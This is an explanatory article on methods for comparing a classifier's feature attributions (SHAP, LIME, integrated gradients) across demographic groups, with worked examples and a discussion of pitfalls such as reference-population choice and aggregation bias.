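# Comparing a Classifier's Explanations Between Groups: Methods, Evidence and Pitfalls

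## What is a local explanation, and why compare explanations between groups?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay, or patients into sick and healthy. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from past data, and the rules are often too complicated for anyone to read. Explanation methods partly address this by estimating how much each fact about a case raised or lowered the result of a single prediction.

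Comparing explanations between groups means collecting such estimates for many cases, summarising them separately for each group, such as men and women or the patients of two hospitals, and checking where the summaries differ. A difference can mean that the classifier relies on different information for different people, but it can also come from the groups' data, the explanation method or chance. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing these causes.

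### Scores and attributions

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat a trained classifier as a function. Its input is a list of features, the recorded facts about a case (such as age, number of past convictions or the brightness of one pixel), and its output is a single number, the score. A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. Explanations usually concern the score because it carries more detail than the decision.

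A local explanation accounts for one prediction. Here it is a vector, a list with one number per feature. Each number, called an attribution, is that feature's contribution to the score for that prediction. Samek and colleagues give an example from a network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the low cement content and below-average age pull the prediction down, and a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them.

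A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to a reference, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For example, attributing a patient's high risk score to a fever means comparing it with the score the patient would have had without the fever. Some methods use a single artificial input as the reference, such as an all-black image. Others use the average over a set of real cases, called the reference population. Changing the reference changes the attributions, even if the classifier stays the same.

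### The Shapley value, worked for two features

One widely used attribution is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the score is the winnings. Write N for the set of all M features, and v(S) for the score one would expect when knowing only the features in the set S. The SHAP value of feature i is then

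$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the features in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights make the result equal to the average of this change over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give an example small enough to do by hand. A model scores the risk of a disease from two symptoms. Patients with both fever and cough score 80 and everyone else scores 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. Now take a patient with both. Someone who knows only about the fever would expect a score of 40, because half of feverish patients also cough. Knowing only about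 the cough gives 40 as well. With two features there are just two orders, each with weight one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 30$$

and cough also gets 30. Lundberg and colleagues described this model to 34 online workers, whom they had not picked for any expertise, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer.

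The two values add up to 60, which is the patient's score minus the average score. A case's SHAP values always sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, but a plainer name is additivity. A patient with a cough but no fever scores 0, and the SHAP values are +10 for cough and −30 for fever, which sum to −20. Cough therefore contributes 30 points for the first patient but only 10 for the second, because the two symptoms interact. In this model, a cough raises the score only if the patient also has a fever.

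Without averaging over the orders, a feature's attribution can fall when the model relies on it more. The Saabas method, an older method for decision trees, has this problem because it follows only the order in which the tree splits. Suppose a second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so that cough matters more. For the patient with both symptoms, the SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35, but the Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25 because the new tree splits on cough first. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that rule out such reversals while also keeping local accuracy and assigning zero to missing features.

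The formula does not specify how to compute an expected score when some features are unknown. One can average over cases that share the known features, or over the whole reference population, whether or not they share those features. The two methods agree in the fever example because the symptoms are independent, but they can differ when features are correlated. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, point out that the second method can feed the model unrealistic combinations of values, while the first requires estimating a conditional distribution, which is hard.

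For a linear model the calculation collapses. If the score is w₁x₁ + … + w_Mx_M + b and one treats the features as independent, then

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

This is the coefficient times the distance between the case's value and the mean in the reference population. Suppose each past conviction adds 2 points to a risk score and the average defendant has 3 convictions. A defendant with 5 gets an attribution of +4. One with exactly 3 gets 0, though the model counts convictions in the same way for both. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant term of this explanation as b, but the sum only comes out right if the constant is the average prediction.)

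The computation needed for exact SHAP values grows quickly, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. This is a problem for group comparisons, which need an explanation for every case. For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster exact method that explains a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### Three other methods

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that model are the attributions. LIME works on any classifier, but its fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation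 matches what the classifier computes, is lower where the scores are highly nonlinear even near the case.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. It starts from a baseline input, ideally one with a score near zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, measuring how steeply the score changes with each feature along the way. A feature's attribution is its average slope along the line times the total change in its value, and the attributions sum to the difference between the baseline's score and the actual input's score. Other paths also give attributions that sum to this difference, but they may treat interchangeable features unequally, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes.

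*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that passes the network's output score backwards, one layer at a time, to the input. A basic rule divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each one contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Samek and colleagues measured the method's speed on one image network at about 204 explanations per second, compared with about 6 for integrated gradients.

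These methods can disagree even about a simple function, such as one that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this example, think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. A gap between two groups' explanations can therefore depend on which method the analyst chose.

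### Why one summary for everyone is not enough

A classifier can look accurate overall and still fail one group. Suppose that bright students in the majority tend to study finance, while bright students in a minority tend to study mathematics. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork says in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016) that picking finance students as the bright ones would be "pretty accurate overall", because the majority is so much larger. But it would be unfair to the minority, and less useful than a rule that took the difference into account. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the original version of the example, with slightly different subjects, in which the weaker students in each group choose the other subject.

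Suppose there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and one in five students in each group is bright. In the majority, all 180 bright students study finance and 180 other students study mathematics. In the minority, all 20 bright students study mathematics and 20 other students study finance. A rule that selects finance students as bright is right about 960 of the 1,000 students, or 96%. It also selects exactly a fifth of each group, so comparing selection rates would not reveal a problem. Yet it misses every bright student in the minority. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, since accuracy is only 60% for the minority, but not its cause.

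Reading a few explanations sometimes reveals a classifier's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell texts about atheism from texts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on texts it had not seen. A single explanation showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This flaw was easy to find because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts. The bright minority students in Dwork's example are easier to miss. They make up 2% of all students, so ten students picked at random include at least one of them less than one time in five.

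A global ranking of features has a different weakness, which is that it can hide how a classifier treats a minority. Suppose a better classifier uses finance for the majority and mathematics for the minority, and classifies every student correctly. We compute SHAP values for all 1,000 students, with all of them as the reference population, and average the absolute values for each feature. The average is 0.288 for studying finance and 0.032 for studying mathematics, so mathematics seems hardly to matter. Within the minority the order reverses, with mathematics at 0.176 and finance at 0.144. Finance stays that high, although the classifier ignores it for minority students, because nine tenths of the reference population belong to the majority. Herbinger and colleagues use the term aggregation bias when averages fail to describe many of the cases behind them, as the averages over all students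 do here.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, restate Dwork's example as one in which studying finance predicts brightness in the population at large but not in the minority. They argue that this difference makes the finance rule unfair. However, the difference is in the data, and comparing the rule's explanations between the groups would not reveal it. The rule treats finance the same way for everyone, and a fifth of each group studies it, so the average attributions are identical. The second classifier, which has learned the difference, does show a gap, but it is perfectly accurate. An attribution gap therefore doesn't prove unfair treatment, and a classifier without one may still work badly for one group.

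### The datasets that keep coming back

Experiments on group differences often reuse a few public datasets. One involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from a questionnaire. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared its scores with what more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years. Researchers now use these records to train their own classifiers, which predict reoffending within two years from features such as age, type of charge and number of prior convictions. A result "on COMPAS" is therefore often about one of these classifiers rather than the commercial tool. Versions of the data also differ in size. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists 6,172 rows for the two-year file, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses 5,050 defendants.

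The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, with 14 attributes, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used it, and they think the income threshold is a poor choice. In 1994, about 76% of people overall earned less than $50,000, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard logistic regression model is right for 85% of people overall and for 92.7% of women. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the model is better at telling high earners from low earners among women, since guessing "no" for every woman would already be right most of the time.

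To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built Folktables, a software package that draws on a much larger census survey. It offers five prediction tasks, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. Each is available for every US state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task has 1,664,500 people for 2018, which leaves plenty of cases even in fairly small groups. Researchers still use Adult, however. *Where to Intervene?* uses it alongside the Folktables income task.

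## How are many individual explanations combined into one summary for a group?

Explaining every prediction for the Adult dataset produces nearly 684,000 attributions, in a table with one row per person and one column per feature. To compare men with women, an analyst splits the rows by sex and reduces each column to a number or a plot for each group. There are several ways to summarize a column, and the choice can reverse which group a feature appears to matter more for. The result can also change with the scale of the score and the reference population.

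### Five kinds of summary

Write φᵢ(x) for the attribution of feature i in case x, and G for a group of n cases. The signed mean m, the mean absolute value a and the mean square q are

$$m_i(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in G} \phi_i(x), \qquad a_i(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in G} \lvert\phi_i(x)\rvert, \qquad q_i(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in G} \phi_i(x)^2$$

Suppose the four members of group A have attributions of +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4 for income, and the four members of group B have +0.1 each.

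| Summary | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Does the feature raise or lower the group's scores on average? | 0 | +0.1 |
| Mean absolute value | How far does it move a member's score, in either direction? | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean square | The same, with extra weight on large effects | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Rank-based summary | For what share of members is it among the top features? | Depends on the other features | Depends on the other features |
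| Full distribution | How does its effect vary among members? | Half at +0.4, half at −0.4 | All at +0.1 |

Income matters more in group B when measured by the signed mean, but four times as much in group A as in group B when measured by the mean absolute value. Both results are correct because income changes every score in group A substantially, but raises half of them and lowers the other half, so the group's average score does not change.

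Because SHAP values are additive, a group's signed means across all features sum to the group's average prediction minus the reference population's average prediction. If two groups share a reference population, the gaps in their signed means add up to the difference in their average predictions. The other summaries lack this property, so the signed mean is the natural choice for explaining why one group gets higher scores. The mean absolute value is better for measuring how strongly a feature affects individual scores.

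The mean square of the attributions equals the square of their signed mean plus their variance. In group B, every member has the same attribution, so the variance is zero and the mean square comes entirely from the signed mean. In group A, the signed mean is zero and the mean square comes entirely from differences among members.

Analysts often use a summary plot to show the full distribution of attributions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes this plot. Each case is a dot, positioned by its attribution and coloured by the feature's value. Group A would appear as two separate clumps, and the colours might show that one clump contains the cases with high incomes.

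The mean absolute value is the usual single-number summary, and scientists often drop features that score low on it. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that a low-scoring feature can still affect the output. They constructed a function of two features on ring-shaped data. The SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on that feature. This is possible because the SHAP calculation also feeds the function combinations of values from outside the ring, and the outputs there can offset the feature's effect inside it. They had to search for such a function with an optimisation program, so the example doesn't show that the problem is common. Still, a value of zero for one group doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature in that group. For analysts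 who want to drop a feature, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values.

### How much the rankings disagree

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) ranked features in four ways for two models, one predicting income on Adult and one predicting the risk of death on NHANES, a US health survey. They used the mean absolute attribution, the range (the largest attribution minus the smallest), the typical range (from the 5th to the 95th percentile) and the share of cases in which the feature is among the top three.

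On the Adult dataset, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while working hours was for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. On NHANES, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, which suggests that it matters for more than a handful of patients.

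A few members can therefore produce a gap between groups. If one group contains slightly more people with large capital gains, its mean absolute value for capital gain can be higher even though the feature plays no greater role for most of its members. Checking the top-three share as well would help reveal this.

Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools, and all ten used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Seven came back for a second interview, in which they saw the usual ranking first and then all four. Five of the seven said they would investigate features whose rank changed. One, after looking at the top-three ranking, noticed patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. Participants became less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped,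 but they worried about how much time four rankings would take. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order, so some of the new doubts may have come from taking a second look.

### GALE and features that are often absent

In text, most words are absent from most cases, so an analyst has to decide how to count the absences. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, scored the overall importance of word j as

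$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \lvert W_{ij}\rvert}$$

where W_ij is the word's attribution in text i. Because this is based on a sum, frequent words score highly. If "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 900 texts, its score is √9 = 3. If "terrible" has an attribution of 0.4 in each of 10 texts, its score is only √4 = 2.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed two alternatives as part of a framework they call GALE. One divides the sum of absolute attributions by the number of texts in which the word has a non-zero attribution, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.4 for "terrible". The other reduces the LIME score of words whose importance is spread over many classes. It first computes the share p_cj of word j's importance that comes from texts the model assigns to class c. It then measures the spread of these shares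 by their entropy and converts it into a weight:

$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}, \qquad I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

The weight is 1 for the most concentrated words and 0 for the most evenly spread.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the three rankings by deleting words from each text in order of overall importance and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used one classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy, and another that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy. Deleting words by the original LIME score worked only slightly better than deleting them at random, and both alternatives worked clearly better than LIME's score. The simple average was slightly ahead on the reviews, and the entropy weighting was ahead on the 20 topics. With many topics, a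 word that is decisive for one and irrelevant to the others gets a low average, but the entropy weighting keeps its score high.

The original score also grows with the number of texts, which makes it a poor way to compare groups of different sizes. A group four times as large gets twice the score even if its explanations are otherwise identical. Dividing by the number of texts fixes this, but the result depends on which texts are counted. Dividing by all of a group's texts measures how much a word matters in the group overall, while dividing only by the texts where it has an effect measures how much it matters when it appears. Two groups can match on the second measure but differ on the first because one uses the word more often.

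### Normalisation and the scale of the score

van der Linden and colleagues also question whether attributions from different cases are comparable at all. In LIME, their size depends on how many features the explanation includes and on the prediction it approximates. One response is to normalise, dividing each attribution by the total for its case:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\lvert\phi_i(x)\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert\phi_j(x)\rvert}$$

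If each case's attributions are converted to shares of their total before averaging, a case with attributions of 0.4 and 0.1 counts the same as one with 0.04 and 0.01, since the shares are 80% and 20% in both. This keeps cases with extreme scores from dominating the average, but it also gives full weight to cases in which no feature had much effect.

Normalising can also create a gap in a feature that works identically in both groups. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.2 for everyone, while age has 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Income's share of the total attribution is 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, although only the attribution for age differs.

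A comparison between groups also depends on the scale of the score being explained. Many classifiers compute log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and then convert them to a probability p. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the log-odds of everyone in two groups. If everyone in the first group starts at a probability of 50% and everyone in the second at 95%, the feature raises them to 73% and 98% respectively. Its effect is equal in the two groups on the log-odds scale, but more than seven times as large in the first group on the probability scale.

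The sign of an attribution can even depend on whether the model's output is expressed in log-odds or probability. For example, if a model has a single feature and the reference population is four people, three with log-odds of 0 and one with 8, the average is 2 in log-odds and about 62% in probability. Someone with log-odds of 1 has a probability of 73%, so the feature's attribution for this person is −1 on the log-odds scale but about +0.11 on the probability scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports such reversals and finds that the most important feature can also differ between the probability and the final yes-or-no decision. Chen and colleagues found that the order of features changed between log-odds and probability for a model predicting mortality. They consider probabilities easier for non-technical colleagues to understand. A comparison meant to explain different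 approval rates should use probabilities or decisions, since log-odds attributions do not add up to a difference in rates.

### Choosing the reference population

For a linear model, the signed mean of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in the group G and its mean in the reference population R:

$$m_i(G) = w_i\,(\bar{x}_i^{\,G} - \bar{x}_i^{\,R})$$

In the earlier risk score example, each past conviction adds 2 points and the average defendant has 3 convictions. Suppose a third of the defendants live in a city and average 5 convictions, while the rest live elsewhere and average 2. If the baseline is the average for all defendants, the signed mean for convictions is +4 in the city and −2 elsewhere. Each value is the group's average difference from the population, multiplied by the same coefficient of 2. Both signed means become zero if each group is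 measured against its own average.

When a group serves as its own reference population, a feature's SHAP values average to zero for nonlinear models too, provided the method fills in unknown features from the whole reference population. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that each SHAP value is then an average of comparisons between the case and each member of the reference population. Swapping the two sides of a comparison reverses the sign of every attribution. Each pair of group members is compared in both directions, so the attributions cancel. Their absolute values do not cancel, and the mean absolute value measures how much the feature separates the group's members from one another.

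Chen and colleagues showed this effect with a neural network that predicts death within 15 years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man, first against 1,000 people drawn at random and then against 1,000 men over 60. Age and sex dominated the first explanation. In the second, sex had no effect, age had less, and physical activity had much more. When 1,137 older men were compared with other older men, their attributions for age centred on zero. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing reference populations by traits such as age and sex, which people generally cannot change to reduce their risk. Two studies of ageing, *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging* and *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*, likewise compare each person with others of about the same age. Matching people in this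 way makes sense for advising a patient, but it removes the average differences that a comparison between groups is meant to find. Methods that recompute all attributions inside each group also remove these differences.

A shared reference population dominated by the majority can by itself create a gap between groups. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring every man and no women, in an applicant pool that is 90% male. Against this pool, a man's sex has an attribution of only 0.10, since the average score is already 0.9, and a woman's has an attribution of −0.90. By mean absolute value, sex seems nine times as important for women, although the model applies the same rule to everyone. With a reference population of half men and half women, the values are +0.50 and −0.50, and the gap in mean absolute values disappears.

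Balancing every feature in this way can produce misleading attributions, however. On the Adult dataset, Merrick and Taly tried a reference population in which all possible values of a feature were equally likely. For one person with no capital gain, the attribution for capital gain was −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the real data was the reference. Over 90% of people in the dataset have no capital gain, but almost everyone in the artificial population had one.

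The reference population can also be a group chosen to suit the question. Merrick and Taly examined a loan application that a model had rejected because it put the risk of default at 28%. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, income, credit score and ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. *Do not explain without context* (2021) reports a similar experiment, in which an applicant who had defaulted was compared with three groups: all customers, those who had repaid and those who had defaulted. The first two comparisons gave similar explanations because most customers had repaid.

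*RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset as the reference population makes little difference, as long as their distributions match. The size of the reference sample can matter a great deal, though. For a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly estimated the attribution of the hour of day and got a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15 rentals with 100 reference cases, compared with 0 to 5 with the full test set. More cases reduce this kind of error, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that switching to a different population changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

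The bicycle example also shows a limit of the mean absolute value. The hour's average attribution was only 3 rentals, yet the hour had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some reference cases and lowered it relative to others. Taking absolute values stops the SHAP values of different group members from cancelling, but effects may already have cancelled within each member's SHAP value.

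### Comparisons that do not add up

With three or more groups, pairwise comparisons should ideally be consistent. The explanation of the difference from A to B should be the reverse of the one from B to A, and the explanations from A to B and from B to C should add up to the one from A to C. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) found that averaged integrated gradients do not meet these conditions. They trained a classifier to predict which group a case belongs to. For each pair of groups, they used members of the first as baselines for members of the second, explained the score for belonging to the second group, and averaged the results.

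The explanations conflicted because the comparison from A to B explained the score for B, while the comparison from B to A explained the score for A. Averaging over the scores for all groups gave zero for every feature, as one would expect if the scores are probabilities, which sum to 1 for any input. Plumb and colleagues instead developed a method that looks for changes in feature values that turn one group into another. It defines all of these changes relative to a single group, so they must be consistent.

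They also write that integrated gradients would be consistent if every comparison explained the same score. That is true of the total, but not of each feature when features interact. The disease model from earlier gives 80 points to patients with both fever and cough, written as 80 × fever × cough. When patients with neither symptom are compared directly to patients with both, integrated gradients and the Shapley rule each assign 40 points to fever and 40 to cough. Suppose the comparison instead goes through patients who have only a fever. The first step leaves the score at 0, so both features get 0. The second step adds only the cough, which gets all 80, so the two steps add up to 0 for fever and 80 for cough.

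Measuring every group against the same reference population and then subtracting the results avoids the contradiction, because differences between fixed numbers always add up. The gap still depends on the reference population. For example, the gap between patients with both symptoms and patients with only a fever is 40 points for each feature when the reference is patients with no symptoms. When the reference is patients with only a fever, the gap is 0 points for fever and 80 for cough.

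## Does a gap in average attributions mean that the classifier reasons differently?

Average attributions alone cannot show whether a classifier uses a feature in the same way for two groups, because they depend on both the values the feature takes in each group and the attribution each value receives. The averages can differ simply because the groups have different feature values. They can also match when the same value raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other.

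### Two counterexamples

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x from a single feature x, whose mean is 7 in group A, 3 in group B and 5 in the reference population. By the formula for linear models, the average attribution of x is 2 × (7 − 5) = +4 in group A and 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 in group B. The classifier still doubles x for everyone, and a member of either group with x = 6 gets an attribution of +2. An analyst who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that x helps one group and hurts the other.

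Now suppose the score is 2xs, where s is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The groups are equally large, and in both of them x is +1 for half the members and −1 for the other half. Raising x from −1 to +1 adds 4 points to the score in group A and takes away 4 points in group B. With both groups as the reference population, the expected score is 0 for someone who knows neither feature. It is still 0 for someone who knows only x or only s, because the other feature is positive and negative equally often. So

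$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2xs-0) = xs$$

Half of each group has an attribution of +1 for x and the other half −1, so the two groups have the same signed mean (0), the same mean absolute value (1) and the same full distribution. The attributions of s also equal xs, so they don't distinguish the groups either. The difference appears only in a plot of the attribution of x against the value of x, where the points rise from left to right in group A and fall in group B.

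Summarising attributions only by their absolute size would miss a reversal like the one above. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* averages absolute SHAP values in samples of 100 patients from each racial and ethnic group, but it compares the direction of the effects too. Differences can also cancel between subgroups. Giudici and Neelakantan show in *Shapley values and fairness* that a model can look fair overall but be unfair once a third variable is held fixed.

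### Splitting the difference in average predictions

SHAP gaps do have one exact interpretation. With a shared reference population, as noted earlier, they add up to the difference in average predictions:

$$E[f \mid A] - E[f \mid B] = \sum_i \bigl[m_i(A) - m_i(B)\bigr]$$

The left side is the demographic parity difference, measured on the score. The right side sums each feature's gap in signed mean attribution. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) derives the same sum differently. It divides each person's prediction by the share of the population in that person's group, makes the result negative for one of the two groups, and computes Shapley values for it. Shapley values scale with the quantity they explain, so each feature's average Shapley value equals its SHAP gap.

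*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, applies the formula to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. The classifier predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women are equally likely to default, but some scenarios add errors to the women's records.

| Scenario | Change to the simulation | Women's average predicted risk, compared with men's | Features with a gap |
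|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About equal | None |
| B | Records understate women's income | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Records understate women's late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Training labels understate women's defaults | About equal | None |
| E | As in D, plus a "brand X" purchase score that correlates with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
| F | As in E, and records understate women's job history | About equal | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
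| G | As in F, with sex as an input | Lower | Sex and job history |

In scenario D, the faulty labels have no visible effect because none of the features correlates with sex, so the classifier cannot reproduce the error. In scenario E, it can do so through the purchase score. In scenario F, the average predictions match, but women who don't shop at brand X get worse scores than they should. Adding sex as an input moves the whole gap for the purchase score to sex and leaves the gap for job history unchanged. The SHAP tutorial uses this difference to distinguish errors in the labels from errors in the features.

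Every gap in the table arises because men and women have different feature values, not because a feature works differently for the two groups. The classifier consists of 500 decision trees with a single split each, so its log-odds score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The features therefore cannot interact, and a given job history adds the same amount to a man's score as to a woman's.

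A gap also doesn't show why the values differ. The tutorial warns that scenario B would look the same if women really earned less, though the remedy would differ. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a disparity among features ignores causal relations between them. For example, if low income causes late payments, a gap for late payments may come from income.

*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) compared groups' average SHAP values from a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, using data from All of Us, a large US health research programme. The model's average predicted risk was 29.9% for White participants, 38.7% for Hispanic or Latino participants and 41.5% for Black or African American participants. On average, income lowered the predicted risk by 1.2 percentage points for White participants and raised it by 2.6 points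 for Black participants. This 3.8-point gap is about a third of the difference in predicted risk between the two groups. Kambara and colleagues observed that the SHAP values tended to follow the groups' feature values, and White participants had higher average incomes. The averages don't show whether the same income has the same effect on predicted risk in each group.

A significance test doesn't answer that question either. It helps to rule out chance, but a highly significant gap can still come entirely from different feature values. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) developed a test of whether a feature contributes equally to two groups' outcomes. On census income data, they found that age, working hours and marital status drive the difference between men and women. They also write that group fairness requires every feature's contribution to be equal across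 groups. For SHAP gaps this is too strict, since the gaps only have to sum to zero, as they roughly do in scenario F.

However, they usefully point out that the signs of the two averages matter. If income raises acceptance rates for both sexes but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its role helps women. Both cases can produce the same gap, so the two averages are worth reporting alongside it.

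### Different values or different credit

Demographers have long faced a similar problem. One population may have a higher death rate because it is older or because people of the same age die more often. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these two causes. The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca independently developed regression versions for wage gaps in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method, in which the outcome is yes or no, every feature is categorical and the regression is linear.

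The same algebra works for attributions. For one feature, write p_A(v) for the share of group A with the value v, and r_A(v) for the average attribution of the feature among those members. Then the gap in signed means is

$$\sum_v \frac{r_A(v)+r_B(v)}{2}\,\bigl[p_A(v)-p_B(v)\bigr] \;+\; \sum_v \frac{p_A(v)+p_B(v)}{2}\,\bigl[r_A(v)-r_B(v)\bigr]$$

The first sum is the value part, which comes from the groups having different feature values. The second is the credit part, which comes from the same value receiving different attributions in the two groups. The formula requires values that occur in both groups, so an analyst would sort a continuous feature such as income into bands.

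In the example with the score 2x, suppose x is always 1 or 9. Three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B have the value 9, so the means are 7 and 3. In both groups, the value 9 has an attribution of +8 and the value 1 has an attribution of −8. The value part is 8 × 0.5 + (−8) × (−0.5) = 8, which is the entire gap, and the credit part is zero.

In the example with the score 2xs, the split doesn't reveal that the classifier treats the groups differently. The value part is zero because x has the same distribution in both groups. The credit part is also zero, because group A gets 2 points more credit than group B when x = +1 and 2 points less when x = −1. An analyst can detect the difference by inspecting the individual differences in credit, by averaging their absolute values, which here gives 2, or by comparing matched cases from the two groups.

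Most published uses of the method split gaps in outcomes rather than gaps in attributions. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, a study of decisions to list patients for liver transplants, uses SHAP to rank features and separately applies a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition to the gaps between demographic groups. The decomposition divides each gap into a part that measured characteristics explain and a part they don't.

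*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends the split to any kind of model and applies it to the difference in body mass index between British and American men, with gut bacteria as the features. Each group has its own model, f_A or f_B. The structure effect is the average difference between the two models' predictions for the same people, with each group weighted equally. The composition effect is the difference between the groups' means after averaging the two models' predictions for each person. Koh divides the composition effect among the features by switching them from one group's values to the other's. This creates hybrid cases with some features from each group, so Koh pairs members of the two groups to keep the changes made by the switches as small as possible.

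If a single classifier doesn't receive group membership as an input, f_A and f_B are the same function, so the structure effect in Koh's formula is zero. The whole difference in average predictions then comes from the features. If group membership is an input, an analyst can obtain f_A by setting it to A for everyone, and f_B by setting it to B.

### Why the same value can earn different credit

An attribution gap for a single feature can have a credit part even if the classifier has no information about group membership. With a shared reference population, two cases that agree on every feature get identical attributions. But the Kitagawa split holds only that feature fixed, and the groups may differ in the others.

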